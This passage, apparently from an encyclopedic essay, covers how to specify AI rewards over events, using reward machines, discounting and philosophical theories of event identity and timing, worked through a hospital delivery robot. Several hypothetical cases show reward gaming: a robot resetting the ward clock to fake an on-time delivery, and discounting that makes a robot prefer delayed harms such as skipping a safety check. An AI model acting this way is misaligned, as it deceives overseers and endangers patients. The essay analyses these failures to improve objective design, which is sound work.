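# Specifying AI objectives over events whose timing and identity are contested

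## How a reward comes to depend on an event

An event-based objective rewards or penalises an artificial agent when something happens, such as a parcel arriving, a program passing its tests or a person getting hurt. Such objectives are attractive because people often care about events, and because an instruction like "give 10 points for each delivery" looks complete. The instruction still needs a rule that fixes which events count as deliveries, how many there were and when each took place. Ordinary wording often doesn't settle these questions, and sometimes the facts don't either. No established field studies the problem under one name. Philosophers have long argued about what events are, and computer scientists have built formal languages for rewarding them, but connecting the two bodies of work requires further argument.

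### Rewards, returns and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number to what the agent does or brings about. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives several examples of rewards that depend on events. A recycling robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A robot arm receives a reward of 1 for each object "successfully picked up and placed". The chapter does not define a successful placement, because its subject is learning.

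An *episode* is one run of a task, after which no more reward counts. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted: each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number no greater than 1. Seen from the start of the episode, the return is

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward that follows the first action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth the full 10 at the first step, 8.1 at the third and about 5.9 at the sixth.

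Discounting makes the timing of an event matter even when the objective sets no deadline. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a maze robot receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because it receives the same reward whether it escapes after ten steps or a thousand.

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. Its objective adds 10 for each medicine delivered before 17:00 and subtracts 100 for each patient harmed, and one afternoon shift is one episode. Time enters this objective through the deadline, which is a clock time, and through the discount, which counts steps. These steps can be successive stages of decision of any length, so the number of steps need not be proportional to the time elapsed.

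### A small reward machine

Suppose the environment's state records where the robot is, what time it is and how each patient is doing, but not what the robot is carrying. The state is then the same whether the robot arrives at the ward desk with a medicine or without one, so a rule based only on the latest step can't reward arriving with the medicine without also rewarding arriving empty-handed.

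Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, deal with such cases by means of a *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that reads the sequence of labelled events and pays out rewards. It starts from a finite vocabulary P of event names. A *labelling function* L takes each change in the environment, given as the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of names that apply to it:

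L : S × A × S → 2^P

where S is the set of environment states, A the set of actions and 2^P the collection of all subsets of P. The machine has a finite set U of internal states, one of them the starting state, and possibly some terminal states at which the task ends. One rule takes the current internal state and the current set of labels to the next internal state. A second rule takes the same two inputs to a reward. (This is the simple version. In the general one, the machine's output at each step is a whole reward function instead of a number.)

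Toro Icarte and colleagues' own example rewards an agent that fetches coffee and then reaches an office without breaking any decorations on the way. A machine for the hospital robot can follow the same plan, with the vocabulary *pharmacy*, *ward*, *late* and *harm* and two internal states, "empty" and "loaded":

- In "empty", the label *pharmacy* moves the machine to "loaded" and pays nothing.
- In "loaded", the label *ward* moves it back to "empty". It pays 10 if *late* is absent and 0 if *late* is present.
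- In either state, the label *harm* adds −100 to whatever else the step pays.

Here is a short shift in which nothing goes wrong.

| Step | Clock | What happens | Labels | Internal state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:05 | Robot takes the first medicine | *pharmacy* | loaded | 0 |
| 2 | 16:15 | Robot crosses the building | none | loaded | 0 |
| 3 | 16:25 | Robot leaves the medicine at the ward desk | *ward* | empty | 10 |
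| 4 | 16:32 | Robot takes the second medicine | *pharmacy* | loaded | 0 |
| 5 | 16:45 | Robot crosses the building | none | loaded | 0 |
| 6 | 16:58 | Robot leaves the medicine at the ward desk | *ward* | empty | 10 |

With γ = 0.9, the return is 8.1 + 5.9 = 14.0. Adding *late* to the labels at step 6 lowers the return to 8.1, and adding *harm* at step 5 instead lowers it to −51.6, even though the robot's movements could be identical in all three cases.

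The machine receives all its information about the hospital through L. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as converting a sequence of labels into a sequence of rewards. It cannot correct wrong labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that without a suitable labelling function, a reward machine cannot represent even a task that needs no memory. If reaching some state earns a reward, L has to produce a label for that state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes a "perfect" labelling function in its problem definition. In a working system, an *event detector* (a sensor, a program, a model or a person) stands in for L and makes mistakes. But calling a labelling function "perfect" assumes that there is a correct set of labels against which to judge the detector.

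### States, events and processes

Toro Icarte and colleagues call the members of P high-level events. But in their office world, an event occurs whenever the agent *is at* a marked location, and a philosopher would call being at a location a state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) traces the classic four-part typology to Gilbert Ryle and Zeno Vendler. An activity, such as walking uphill, has no natural finishing point, and each part of it is the same kind of activity. An accomplishment, such as climbing a mountain, can reach a culmination. An achievement, such as reaching the top, is a culmination and takes no time. A state, such as knowing the way, can last, but it makes no sense to ask how long it took. For rewards, a coarser division is usually enough: the *state* of the medicine being on the ward, the *event* of a delivery, and the *process* of delivering.

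Mourelatos (1978), in *Events, processes, and states*, defines events as occurrences that are inherently countable. "Mary capsized the boat" means that there was at least one capsizing, and we can add "twice" or "three times". By this test, a delivery is an event, but the medicine's presence on the ward is not, because we measure it in hours.

Whether a reward depends on a state, an event or a process changes what a robot learns, even when the totals are equal. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for every step that the medicine is on the ward, continuing forever, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when it begins, the same as a single reward of 10 for the delivery. But the robot also receives the state reward if a nurse brings the medicine, and that reward stops when the patient swallows the pill. The robot receives the event reward once, whatever happens to the medicine afterwards. Rewarding the process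 is worse than either, because a robot that receives 1 for each step spent delivering does best by taking the longest route. It need never arrive, since "the robot is delivering the medicine" does not imply that the robot has delivered it.

A designer can sometimes switch freely between these forms. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a cart that must keep a pole upright, and gives two rewards that both favour balancing for as long as possible. One is 1 for every step without a failure, and the other is −1 at each failure. Switching between them is easy because the chapter defines failure exactly, as the pole tipping past a given angle or the cart running off its track. Words like "delivered" and "harmed" don't come with such an exact definition.

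In the most abstract account of change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Georg Henrik von Wright, a change is an ordered pair of an initial state and an end state. Von Wright was not writing about rewards, but L's input contains such a pair, so L can in principle label arriving at a place differently from being there. The labelling function in *RM-VLM* (2026) takes one environment state at a time, so it can label the robot as at the ward but not as arriving there, and the machine has to recover the arrival from what came before. The hospital machine works this way. A robot that idles at the desk for three steps produces the label *ward* three times, but the machine is in "loaded" only at the first, so only the first produces a reward.

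### Why some event rewards need memory

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the latest state and action, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on earlier history. Rewards for events are often non-Markovian, as *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) pointed out. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a health-care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and is penalized if it fails to prevent a second pill within that window. Whether taking a pill now is good or bad depends on whether the patient has already taken one, perhaps hours ago. In the paper's simplest case, the agent receives a reward only the first time a goal becomes true. This needs just one extra bit of memory, to record whether the goal has already been true.

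An agent can learn the wrong behavior if its state omits the history its reward depends on. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, consider a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it and has not yet had it. Without that history in its state, the robot may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make.

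A reward machine stores the missing memory in its internal state. Once that state is combined with the environment state, the reward no longer depends on history, so standard learning methods apply again. But the memory is finite, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can express a reward that depends on counting how many times the agent has reached a state. A reward machine can give a flat 10 per delivery, but not a bonus that grows without limit with every delivery, because that would require a running total.

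### What happened, how many times, and when

Written out for a shift with N deliveries and M injuries, the hospital robot's return is

G₀ = Σᵢ 10 · dᵢ · γ^(kᵢ − 1) − Σⱼ 100 · γ^(mⱼ − 1)

Here i runs from 1 to N and j from 1 to M; kᵢ is the step of the i-th delivery, dᵢ is 1 if that delivery came before 17:00 and 0 if not, and mⱼ is the step of the j-th injury. The formula leaves three things open that the designer of any event-based objective has to specify.

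Calculating the reward requires a rule for which occurrences count as the event. For example, the rule must cover cases where the robot leaves a medicine outside a locked ward or brings the right drug in the wrong dose.

The number of events counted determines N and M. A tray with three medicines for one patient is worth 10 or 30, depending on whether it counts as one event or three. The machine above can also undercount. L returns a set that either contains *harm* or doesn't, so knocking over two patients in the same step is penalized by 100 instead of 200 unless the vocabulary has a separate name for each patient's injury.

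*When did each occur?* The answer enters twice, through the exponent and through dᵢ.

An *event* is a particular happening with a place and a time. Casati and Varzi (2008) observe in *Event Concepts* that people also commonly think of events as repeatable, as when somebody takes the same walk every Sunday, but an objective that rewards *each* delivery has to count particular happenings. An *event description* is the words or code used in an objective to pick out an event, such as "medicine delivered" or the label *ward*. A *reading* is one precise way of specifying which happenings count, how many there are and when each occurs. It is an *admissible reading* if the wording and accepted usage of the description do not rule it out.

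### Four troubles that look alike

Suppose the second medicine is on the ward desk at 17:30, and neither the log nor any witness shows whether it arrived before 17:00. The answer is *unknown*, but it exists, and camera footage might reveal it. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation with a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot assigns a 0.6 probability of gold to a cell that holds pyrite. In the paper's framework, a true labelling function determines the reward, and the robot has to act without seeing that function.

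In another version of the case, the robot sets the tray on the desk at 16:58, a nurse picks it up at 17:03, and everybody knows both times. If "delivered" can mean either set down or received, and nothing in the wording or in hospital usage excludes either meaning, then "delivered before 17:00" is *indeterminate*, because it is true on one admissible reading and false on another. The return is 14.0 or 8.1 depending on the reading, and a better sensor would only time both moments more precisely. Casati and Varzi describe a view of this kind, which they associate with W. V. Quine and David Lewis. On this view, many things happen, each with precise boundaries, but it may be semantically indeterminate which of them our words refer to. Casati and Varzi are discussing language, not rewards, but applied to reward machines the view implies that each admissible reading has its own labelling function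 and that no fact about the hospital makes one of them the true one, so somebody has to choose.

An answer is *disputed* when people disagree on it, either about what happened or about whether what happened counts as the event. For example, a patient has a bruise after a robot passes, and the patient's daughter and the robot's operator argue over whether the robot harmed anyone. Footage could end the argument if they disagree about whether the robot touched the patient, but not if they agree that it did and disagree about whether a bruise is harm. The term *contested* covers both cases. The parties lack a procedure that both will accept, and they may need one even when one side is plainly wrong.

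Finally, the agent may *alter* the answer. Suppose the robot reaches the ward at 17:05 and sets the ward terminal's clock back ten minutes, so that the terminal records a delivery at 16:55. This can happen even when the true time is known and the word "before" is clear. The designer wants the robot to influence whether deliveries happen, but not to change the recorded answer without making the delivery on time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* excludes this by assuming that reward is computed outside the agent, because that computation defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. A robot that can reset the clock violates this assumption, but one that learns to drop its trays on an unattended desk at 16:59 does not, if the hospital has chosen to count setting trays down as delivering them.

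## When two descriptions name the same event

At 16:45 the hospital robot bumps a trolley, which rolls against a patient's hand and breaks a finger. Suppose the objective now subtracts 100 for each harmful event, instead of for each patient harmed, and the hospital defines a harmful event as anything the robot does that leaves a patient hurt. The incident log has two entries, "robot bumped trolley" and "robot injured patient", and each describes a harmful event. The robot loses 100 if they describe the same event and 200 if they describe two. Footage can't settle which, because nobody disputes what happened. The hospital needs an *identity criterion*, a rule for deciding when two descriptions name the same event.

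Philosophers have argued about such rules since the 1960s, usually over whether Brutus's stabbing of Caesar, who dies of the wound, is the same event as his killing of Caesar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows Thalberg's names for the extreme positions. Radical "unifiers" think events are as coarse-grained as ordinary objects, so one event can have many descriptions. Radical "multipliers" think events are as fine-grained as facts, so almost every new description names a new event. These philosophers were interested in causation, action and the mind, and applying their criteria to a robot's penalties takes further argument.

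### One act under two descriptions

G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that Brutus did one thing to Caesar, which we can describe as a stabbing or, because Caesar died of it, as a killing. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) points out that Brutus presumably reasoned that stabbing Caesar was a good way to kill him. That reasoning would have been futile if Brutus still had a different action to perform after the stabbing.

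Excuses also depend on describing the same act in different ways. In one of Davidson's examples, Cedric intentionally burns a scrap of paper that turns out to be a valuable document. Not knowing that the scrap was the document excuses him for burning the document only because burning the scrap and burning the document were the same act.

Davidson separates an act from its result. Suppose Arthur hides a time bomb in a suitcase and puts the suitcase on an aeroplane, which the bomb destroys. According to Davidson, Arthur's placing of the bomb and his destroying of the aeroplane are one event, but the destruction of the aeroplane is another, which Arthur's act caused. When Arthur destroyed the aeroplane is a further puzzle. Likewise, the robot's bumping of the trolley is its injuring of the patient, while the breaking of the finger is a separate event. A unifier therefore reaches a charge of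 100 because the hospital charges only for what the robot does. If the hospital also charged for the breaking of the finger, a unifier would arrive at 200 too.

Terence Parsons objected to the one-act view with an example. Suppose I turn on the light and thereby alert a burglar. If this is a single event, it is both a turning on and an alerting, and it is of both the light and the burglar. It seems to follow that I turned on the burglar and alerted the light. Davidson answers that the burglar belongs in the description of an effect. On his account, to alert the burglar was to do something that caused the burglar to become alert, and what I did was turn on the light. A programmer who merges the two log entries faces the same difficulty. If the merged record has the verbs "bumped" and "injured" and the objects "trolley" and "patient", a search could return the false result that the robot injured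 the trolley. A unifier's log should record one act and list its effects separately.

### Why Kim counts two events

On Jaegwon Kim's theory, an event is the exemplification of a property by an object at a time. Kim writes it as [x, P, t], and it exists if and only if x has P at t. The identity criterion follows from this structure:

[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′

When an event has several participants, the theory uses a relation in place of a property. Many people stab without killing, so stabbing and killing are different relations, and Brutus's stabbing Caesar and his killing Caesar count as different events. Alvin Goldman drew the same conclusion from a similar theory. The robot's bumping and injuring are even more clearly different events, because bumping relates the robot to the trolley and injuring relates it to the patient, so the charge is 200.

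Kim's best argument is that explaining why Brutus killed Caesar isn't the same as explaining why he stabbed him, and Kim wants events to be what we explain. Davidson replies that explanations attach to sentences. An explanation of why Scott died need not explain why the author of *Waverley* died, although Scott was that author and even Kim accepts that there was only one death.

Jonathan Bennett thought that Kim and Davidson were talking past each other. The article *Events* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his explanation, which is based on grammar. "Quisling's betrayal of Norway" names an event, because "betrayal" behaves like an ordinary noun, taking articles and adjectives and having a plural. In "Quisling's betraying Norway", "betraying" still acts as a verb, and the phrase names the fact that Quisling betrayed Norway. The fact that Quisling betrayed Norway is different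 from the fact that he did Norway a disservice, but his betrayal and his disservice were the same event. Kim's phrases "Brutus' killing Caesar" and "Brutus' stabbing Caesar" also name facts, so Kim can be right that those facts differ even if there was only one event.

Kim's theory has a more awkward consequence for adverbs. Sebastian strolls through Bologna at a leisurely pace. Strolling and strolling leisurely are different properties, so his stroll and his leisurely stroll should be two events, which almost nobody believes. Kim's main reply is that the leisurely stroll *includes* the stroll, much as a table includes its top, so they are different but not wholly separate. *The Ontology of Events*, which proposes its own criterion, rejects the comparison because a table includes its top by having it as a part. The Internet Encyclopedia's article explains that the stroll and the leisurely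 stroll take up exactly the same stretch of space and time, so neither can have a part that the other lacks.

Kim can also fall back on treating "leisurely" as a description of the stroll rather than part of what makes it the event it is. But this weakens his own case for the theory, because explaining the leisurely stroll would then mean explaining why an event had a certain property, and Kim wanted to explain why an event occurred.

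Adverbs cause serious trouble for a penalty. If a nurse adds a third entry, "robot bumped trolley at speed", the charge rises to 300 on Kim's main view, so the robot's score depends on how fully the staff write their reports. Kim suggests limiting the properties that constitute events to those that figure in the laws of some theory, whether scientific or common-sense. A hospital could list such properties, but the list would then determine the charge.

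Kim's account of what events are may not require his way of counting them. Bennett (1991), in *Précis of Events and their Names*, accepts that an event is an instance of a property but denies that this settles what event names refer to. Varzi (2002), in *Events, Truth, and Indeterminacy*, develops the point. The property involved in Brutus's stabbing of Caesar is much richer than stabbing. It is something like stabbing with a sharp knife, very violently, and so on through details that nobody will ever list in full. The property involved in Brutus's killing of Caesar is equally rich. The two may be the same property, in which case Kim's own formula yields one event, but the words "stabbing" and "killing" give too little detail to show whether they are.

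### Could Caesar have survived?

Another argument for two events, which Goldman used, doesn't depend on Kim's theory. Caesar could have survived the stabbing, since the knife might have missed everything vital, but he could not have survived the killing, because no victim survives a killing. By Leibniz's law, if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. The stabbing and the killing differ in whether Caesar could have survived them, so they must be different events.

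Varzi replies that a sentence like "Caesar could have survived the killing" can mean two things. Taken *de dicto*, it is about whatever "the killing" would pick out in other possible situations. It then means that in some possible situation Brutus kills Caesar and Caesar survives that killing, which is false. The matching claim about the stabbing is true, but this difference doesn't show that two events took place, so the argument is invalid on this reading. Similarly, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, though they could have picked out different heavenly bodies.

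Taken *de re*, the sentence means that Caesar could have survived the particular event that took place in Rome. Leibniz's law now applies, and the argument is valid. But if the stabbing was the killing, the claims about each are about the same event and must be true or false together. Only someone who already believes there were two events can accept one claim and reject the other, so the argument is circular.

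The reply depends on Saul Kripke's view, which Varzi shares, that identical things are necessarily identical. Davidson instead wrote that the stabbing was in fact, though not necessarily, the killing. Varzi concedes that if Davidson were right, the objection would not quite apply, because we could compare the stabbing and the killing in other possible situations without first deciding whether they are one event. Even so, someone would have to show how that comparison establishes a difference between the actual stabbing and the actual killing.

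Varzi also stresses that this defeats an argument for two events but leaves open whether there were two. So in the hospital case, a lawyer can't establish a charge of 200 just by observing that the patient could have come through the bump unhurt but not the injuring. The operator's lawyer also can't establish a charge of 100 by pointing out the mistake in that argument.

### Causes, places and possible regions

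Davidson wanted a rule under which the stabbing is the killing but two unrelated changes in one object remain distinct. In 1969 he proposed that x and y are a single event just when they share every cause and every effect:

x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z)

The rule is attractive because it gives each event its own position in the network of causes, somewhat as each object has its own position in space. *The Ontology of Events* notes that the rule would also explain why investigators who find the same causes and effects have such good evidence that two descriptions name the same event.

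Davidson thought the criterion avoided formal circularity because no identity sign appears to the right of "if and only if". Quine objected that z still ranges over events, and that talk of "every event" already assumes which events are the same and which are different. To apply the criterion, we need to know whether two events share a cause, and so whether the cause of one is the same event as the cause of the other. By the criterion, that depends on whether those causes have the same effects, which include the two events we began with.

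*The Ontology of Events* adds a counterexample that doesn't rely on circularity. A traveller looks at a map of Canada and forms two beliefs, that Manitoba is a province and that Alberta is a province. Looking at the map causes both belief formations. If mental events have no effects, as some philosophers think, they trivially have the same effects too, so the criterion counts them as one event. They are plainly two events, since the beliefs have different contents.

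In 1985 Davidson abandoned the causal criterion and adopted Quine's, which John Lemmon had also suggested. Under this criterion, events are identical if and only if they occur in the same place at the same time. It is simple and avoids the circularity of the causal criterion. Vague boundaries don't undermine it either, since events that share the same vague boundaries can still be identical.

Davidson himself had raised the standard objection to Quine's rule in 1969. A metal ball warms up and rotates through 35 degrees during the same minute. The warming and the rotation take up the same place and time, so by Quine's rule they are one event, yet they seem to be two. Davidson suggested that both might be identical with the motions of the ball's particles over that minute. The particles' random jiggling, which is heat, can't be separated in space from their turning with the ball, because the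 same particles do both at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the counterexample appears to stand. A defender of the rule can still accept that the warming is the rotation, arguing that every rival rule also has some odd result.

Davidson noticed that Quine's rule also provides no way to count events, a limitation that matters more for a penalty. The whole bump has its own place and time, but so do its first half and every shorter stretch of it. Tables are much easier to count than "objects" because the word "table" specifies what counts as one. A penalty per "event" lacks such a specification, even if it applies only to "harmful" events.

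David Lewis's theory also uses place and time, but it covers possible occurrences as well as actual ones. In *Events*, Lewis (1986) defines an event as a property of regions of space and time, and he takes a property to be a class. The class contains every region in which the event occurs, in our world and in other possible worlds (complete ways things could have been), with at most one region from each world. Events are the same if and only if their classes have the same members. The ball's warming and its rotation occupy the same region in our world, but in some possible world the ball rotates without warming. The region where it does so belongs only to the rotation's class, so the warming and the rotation are different events.

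Lewis gives other examples of events that share a region, including two chemical reactions in one flask and an imaginary battle in the same space as a philosophy conference, fought by goblins whose matter passes through ours. He assumes that for any two events, one could have occurred somewhere without the other. If two supposed events were inseparable in every possible world, his theory of causation would not need both.

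One drawback of the theory is Lewis's belief that other possible worlds are as real as ours, although he notes that people who reject his assumptions about regions and worlds can rebuild the classes in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the more general worry that treating events as properties makes even this morning's sunrise a universal that happens to have a single instance, when we might have expected it to be a particular event. Lewis also admits that he has described what kind of thing an event is without saying exactly which things of that kind are events. He warns against treating an event's exact time and participants as essential to it, because then the slightest change would replace it with a different event.

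Some philosophers prefer a middle position, on which the two descriptions name distinct but related events. Jones (2013) argues in *The Constitution of Events* that the stabbing *constitutes* the killing when it occurs in the right circumstances, but is not identical to it. *The Ontology of Events* proposes instead that events differ if and only if they involve different objects. On this view, the ball's warming and its rotation are distinct only if one involves an object that the other doesn't, such as a burner under the ball.

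### What the collision costs

The criteria also give conflicting results for another kind of incident. Suppose a hot metal tray slides off the robot onto a patient's forearm, bruising and burning the same patch of flesh over the same few seconds. This time the hospital penalizes harmful changes in the patient, so it has to decide whether the bruising and the burning are one event.

| Identity criterion | Bumping the trolley and injuring the patient | Bruising and burning the same flesh |
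|---|---|---|
| Same object, property and time (Kim) | 200 | 200 |
| Same causes and effects (Davidson in 1969) | 100, provided the bumping and the injuring share all their causes and effects | 200 |
| Same place and time (Quine, later Davidson) | 100 if "injuring" names only the robot's act, 200 if it also takes in the broken finger | 100 |
| Same regions across possible worlds (Lewis) | 100 or 200, depending on which event "injuring" names | 200 |

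In the trolley case, the causal criterion's answer depends on whether we already think the injuring and the bumping are the same event. Davidson would say that the robot's injuring of the patient caused the trolley to roll, because the injuring was the bumping, while Kim would say that only the bumping caused it, because the injuring was a different event. They agree about every movement of the robot, the trolley and the finger, and the criterion can't settle their remaining disagreement.

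Lewis's theory leaves the trolley case open for another reason. There may be one event that could not occur without a patient getting hurt, and another that is essentially a bump and only happens to hurt somebody. "The robot's injuring of the patient" might refer to the first event by its nature or to the second by its result. If it refers to the bump, the robot loses 100.

In the tray case, three of the criteria give 200, because the heat caused the burning, the weight caused the bruising, and either could have happened without the other. Only Quine's rule gives a different answer, which seems wrong for a hospital that cares how badly its patients are hurt.

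A designer can adopt one of these answers without noticing. Suppose the labelling function has separate names *collision* and *injury*, and the reward machine subtracts 100 for each. The total penalty for the bump is then 200, as it would be on Kim's criterion. With the single name *harm*, the penalty is 100. Bennett's distinction explains the difference, because a label records the fact that something of a certain sort happened at that step, and two labels record two facts even if there was only one event. A machine that subtracts reward for each label therefore penalizes facts, and the size of the penalty depends on the vocabulary.

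### Precise events and imprecise names

Bennett and Varzi doubt that a better theory of events would settle such cases. In their view, questions about event identity are largely questions about which events our words refer to, and our words are imprecise. Varzi gives the example of his own talk. It is unclear whether "my talk" includes his hand-waving or the audience's listening, and several of the events in the room are legitimate candidates for the name. Bennett imagines somebody who stands in the middle of a hurricane and shouts that *this* is Gloria, leaving the rest of us unable to tell how much "this" covers.

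The phrase "Caesar's killing" is loose in the same way. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a killing must include the victim's death, so that the stabbing was only part of the killing. She and Davidson can agree completely that Brutus acted and that Caesar later died. According to Varzi, they use "the killing" for different portions of what happened. He compares them to two people looking at a fountain pen with a cap, one of whom uses "the pen" for the writing instrument alone and the other for the instrument and the cap. Those two people can settle their difference without changing their beliefs about what is on the table.

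If that is right, "the bumping was the injuring" is indeterminate. It is true if "injuring" names only the robot's act, and false if it names the act together with the breaking of the finger. Ordinary usage seems to allow both readings. More evidence would then not settle whether the bumping and the injuring are the same event, just as it would not have helped in the case of the tray set down at 16:58 and picked up at 17:03.

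Varzi mentions two philosophers who reject this account of vagueness, Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson. They think that a vague name refers to something with sharp boundaries that we don't know. On their view, the right charge for the bump would be unknown instead of indeterminate. Varzi finds it hard to believe that the industrial revolution began at a precise moment that historians can never locate. The dispute makes little practical difference to the hospital, which can't look up the boundary whether it is unknowable or nonexistent.

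Varzi and Bennett think reference is more indeterminate for events than for material objects, because what an event name refers to depends heavily on context and on intuitions that follow no principle. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article remarked that it isn't clear the indeterminacy is any worse for events than for objects, which we theorize about well enough. The practical remedy for both is to give more detail when it matters.

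The hospital could say, for example, that two log entries record the same harmful event if and only if they concern the same injury to the same patient. The penalty for the bump is then 100, however many entries the staff make. The rule works even if Kim is right that the robot's act was several events, because the penalty no longer depends on the number of events in Kim's sense. People are at least used to counting injuries, though somebody still has to decide whether a bruise and a burn in the same place are one injury or two.

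Computational linguists face the problem of identity when they mark which passages in a text describe the same event, a task they call *event coreference*. *Events Are Not Simple* (Hovy et al., 2013) distinguishes full identity, no identity and, between them, "quasi-identity", where one passage describes a part of what the other describes, or one member of a group of events. If a supervisor adds "accident at bed 4" to the robot's log, that entry is quasi-identical to "robot bumped trolley", because the bump was part of the accident. An annotator can mark the pair as partly identical, but a reward function has to output a number, so its designer must decide whether to penalize the robot for a part after penalizing it for the whole.

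## When an event begins and ends

A rule for counting harmful events doesn't settle when they happen. Suppose the hospital robot gives a patient the wrong medicine at 14:00, and the patient dies of it at 20:00, after the robot's shift has ended. The objective subtracts 100 for killing a patient. Nobody disputes either time, but the hospital still has to decide when the robot killed the patient, because that time determines how much the discount reduces the penalty and whether the killing falls within the episode.

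### The time of a killing

Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Time of a Killing" (1971) is the classic discussion of when a killing occurs. Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, considers a duel in which one man shoots another at dawn and the wounded man dies at dusk. At noon the victim has been shot but not yet killed, which suggests that the shooting and the killing are different events. But the shooter has nothing left to do after firing, and may himself have died at dawn from the other man's bullet. Bennett agrees with Thomson that no short answer to when the killing happened is fully satisfactory, since "at dawn" suggests that the victim died then and "at dusk" suggests that the shooter did something then.

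Davidson holds that the stabbing of Caesar was the killing, so he must date the killing to the stabbing rather than to the death. In *The Individuation of Events*, Davidson (1969) imagines pouring poison into the water tank of a spaceship before it leaves Earth. The traveller drinks the water on reaching Mars and dies. If the killing is the pouring, it ends when the pouring ends, long before the traveller dies. Davidson accepts this and tries to explain why it sounds wrong. To call an action a killing is to say that it caused a death, and we don't usually say so until the death has happened. Saying "You have killed him" before then sounds less odd the more certain the death is, and odder if the delay is long, because more could prevent the death.

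Davidson also thinks we may be confusing two kinds of description. The rolling of a stone to the bottom of a hill isn't over until the stone is at the bottom, because the description includes the state in which the event ends. But Jones has finished inviting Smith to a party when he drops the card in the post, although he has invited Smith only if the card arrives. "Delivered" could be either kind of description. In the earlier case of the tray set down at 16:58 and picked up at 17:03, the delivery ended at 17:03 if delivering is like rolling a stone to the bottom of a hill, but the robot had finished at 16:58 if delivering is like inviting somebody by post.

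*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* attributes to Thomson the view that a killing lasts from the act until the death. In its example, a queen pours poison into a king's ear and he dies in hospital three days later, so the killing takes three days. This view avoids implying that the killing was over while the king was still alive. But if the queen dies just after pouring the poison, she is dead for most of the three days she spends killing him. Philosophers call this the problem of the acting dead. Varzi describes Thomson's event slightly differently, as the act and the death with a gap between them, so no part of the killing happens on the second day.

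*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* proposes treating the killing as a process. The killing continues in the king's body after the queen has finished acting, just as a cake goes on baking after the baker puts it in the oven. We can say that the baker was baking a cake for two hours before it was baked, so we should be able to say that the queen *was killing* the king before he died. Bennett disagrees. He thinks it is false to say "he is killing him" at dawn when the victim will live for hours. The defence of the process view is that the sentence sounds odd only because most killings are quick. Both sides rely on how sentences sound, which is weak evidence when the sentences are this unusual.

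Bennett's own solution is that the shooter performed one action, a shooting at dawn that *became* a killing at dusk. He separates an action's immediate characteristics, which it has when it occurs, from its delayed characteristics, which it acquires later. Richard Wagner's mother gave birth to him in 1813, but the birth became the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* only when Wagner composed the opera, around 1880. The birth did not therefore last 67 years. A finished action can still acquire a characteristic that depends on its relation to something else, just as a man can become notorious after his death. Bennett finds support in the law, where a prosecutor charges a gunman with assault and changes the charge to homicide when the victim dies.

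Varzi puts the point in terms of names. When Brutus stabs Caesar, "the stabbing" already refers to what he has done, but "the killing" does not. After Caesar dies, both names may refer to that one event. Similarly, a man became the father of the forty-third US president when his son won the election, though nobody new came into existence.

Critics say that this only postpones the problem. Once the duellist is dead, it seems true that the shooter killed him at dawn, many hours before he died. Bennett can accept part of this. He thinks "at dawn" is the right answer for somebody who knows about the action and asks when it took place, but he denies that anybody could have truly said at noon that the shooter had killed the man. *The Vague Time of a Killing* (Silver, 2018) reports a different objection from Lawrence Lombard. He argues that there can't be a killing *unless* there is a death, but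 it doesn't follow that there can't be one *until* there is a death. If Lombard is right, the shot may have been a killing all along. The result is the same for an event detector, since nothing at dawn shows which shots will turn out to be killings.

Silver thinks it is indeterminate which event the killing is, because the definition of "to kill" leaves several candidates. Davidson seems to have moved in this direction too. According to Silver, his later work suggests that "killing" is ambiguous, although he still dated the killer's *action* to the time of the act. *When Did the Killing Occur?* offers another compromise, that we can date killings but less precisely than shootings. This would be enough for a hospital's annual report, which could give the day, but not for applying a discount, which requires dating the event to a particular step.

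### What the date does to the penalty

These philosophers weren't discussing rewards, but their answers put very different prices on the same death. Suppose that γ = 0.99, the robot gives the wrong medicine at the first step, and the patient dies 100 steps later. If the reward function dates the killing at the act, the robot loses the full 100. If it dates the killing at the death, the loss is

100 × 0.99^100 = 36.6

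If the episode ends at step 50, the robot loses nothing. Some deaths come long after any plausible episode would end. Silver mentions James Brady, whom John Hinckley shot in 1981 while trying to assassinate President Reagan. Brady died of the wound in 2014, and the authorities ruled the death a homicide.

Dating penalties at the death gives an agent an incentive to prefer slow harms. Suppose that the robot can skip a safety check and so complete an extra delivery worth 10 at once, but that skipping the check is certain to kill a patient D steps later. Skipping it pays whenever

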